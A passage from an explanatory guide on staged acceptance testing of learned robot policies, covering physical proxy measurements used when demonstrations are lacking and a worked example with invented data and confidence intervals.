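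After simulation, it makes sense to test the policy on a robot in a harness, then on a free robot with a person at the emergency stop, then in ordinary use in a limited area. The policy passes a stage if its falls and violations stay within limits and no score drops by more than an agreed amount from the stage before. If it fails, the designer retrains it and starts again from the first stage, because a fix for one fault can cause another. The designer can test a language model on recorded prompts, then with staff, then with a small share of users. Some habits will appear only in wide use, as ChatGPT's goblins did, so monitoring has to continue after release.

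### Testing without demonstrations

Without recordings of the right behaviour, the designer cannot measure how far the policy's behaviour is from it. The other tests still work, and several physical measurements can partly replace the comparison.

| Test | What to record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-limit contact | How often and how long each joint is at the end of its range | Odd movement in the middle of the range |
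| Action rate | Change in the joint commands from one step to the next | Smooth movement in a strange style |
| Foot slip | Speed of each foot while it bears weight | Everything above the ankles |
| Energy use | Energy divided by the robot's weight and the distance travelled | An efficient shuffle or hop |
| Recovery from pushes | Share of pushes without a fall, by force and direction | Violent recoveries that stay upright |
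| Second simulator | Change in every score | Errors that both simulators share |
| Human judgement | Blind preferences between clips | Forces, heat and rare failures |

BFM-Zero's training penalised joint-limit contact, action rate and foot slip, so low values in simulation mainly show that the policy learned to avoid those penalties. The same measurements on hardware are much more informative. Energy use was not penalised, so it would be a more independent check for that robot.

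Push tests need a repeatable push, such as a weight swung from a fixed height, so that every policy faces the same disturbance. Li and colleagues shoved and kicked their robot manually. After one hard push it took a single smooth step back, and after a strong shove forwards it drew in its arms, ran a few steps and slowed down. These demonstrations show that the robot can recover naturally, but they don't measure how often it does.

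Human judgement is especially important when there are no recordings, because the first six tests miss odd styles of movement for the same reason that physical penalties do. But raters need a reference to judge whether an unfamiliar body moves naturally, so for a six-legged machine it may be better to ask engineers which movement they would trust near people.

### A worked acceptance test

The data in this example are invented. A company has trained a regularised policy for a humanoid robot that carries boxes between shelves, and a control policy without the regulariser. The regularised policy has passed the earlier steps, and the company must decide whether to let the robot work without a harness. It set the thresholds in the table before testing. The brackets give 95% confidence limits.

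| Measure | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind pairs favouring the regularised policy | Whole interval above 60% | 83 of 100 (76% to 90%) | Pass |
| Loss of task success against the control, in simulation | Whole interval below 5 points | 1.8 points (−0.3 to 3.9) | Pass |
| Joint-limit contacts in simulation | Whole interval below 6 an hour | 20 in 10 hours (1.2 to 3.1 an hour) | Pass |
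| Joint-limit contacts on the harnessed robot | Whole interval below 6 an hour | 22 in 2 hours (6.9 to 16.7 an hour) | Fail |
| Falls on the harnessed robot | Upper limit at or below 2% of trips | 0 in 60 trips (up to 4.9%) | Undecided |

For the blind pairs, the standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17/100), or 0.038, so the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of 83%, is about 76% to 90%. This assumes 100 independent answers. If five raters each judged the same 20 pairs, and the correlation between answers on a pair was 0.5, the answers would carry as much information as about 33 independent ones. The interval would widen to about 70% to 96%, which still passes.

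Each policy attempted 1,000 trips. The control completed 950 and the regularised policy 932, a loss in task success of 1.8 percentage points. The company had decided to accept a loss of up to 5 points in exchange for movement that people nearby could predict.

The robot stays on its harness because it hits its joint limits more than five times as often as the simulator predicted. It does its job and raters like the way it moves, but a high preference score cannot compensate for this, because raters cannot see the strain on a motor. The absence of falls in 60 trips doesn't count in the robot's favour either, since the true rate could still be almost 5%. Bringing that upper limit down to 2% would take about 150 trips without a fall.

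The company raises the penalty for joint limits, varies the simulated motors more widely and retrains the policy. It then repeats every test, with new clips for the raters, because the stronger penalty might have made the walk stiff. If the robot now touches a joint limit 4 times in two hours (0.5 to 5.1 an hour), completes 150 trips without a fall and still passes the other tests, the company can remove the harness, keep a person at the emergency stop, and apply the same limits on contacts and falls to the first weeks of work.
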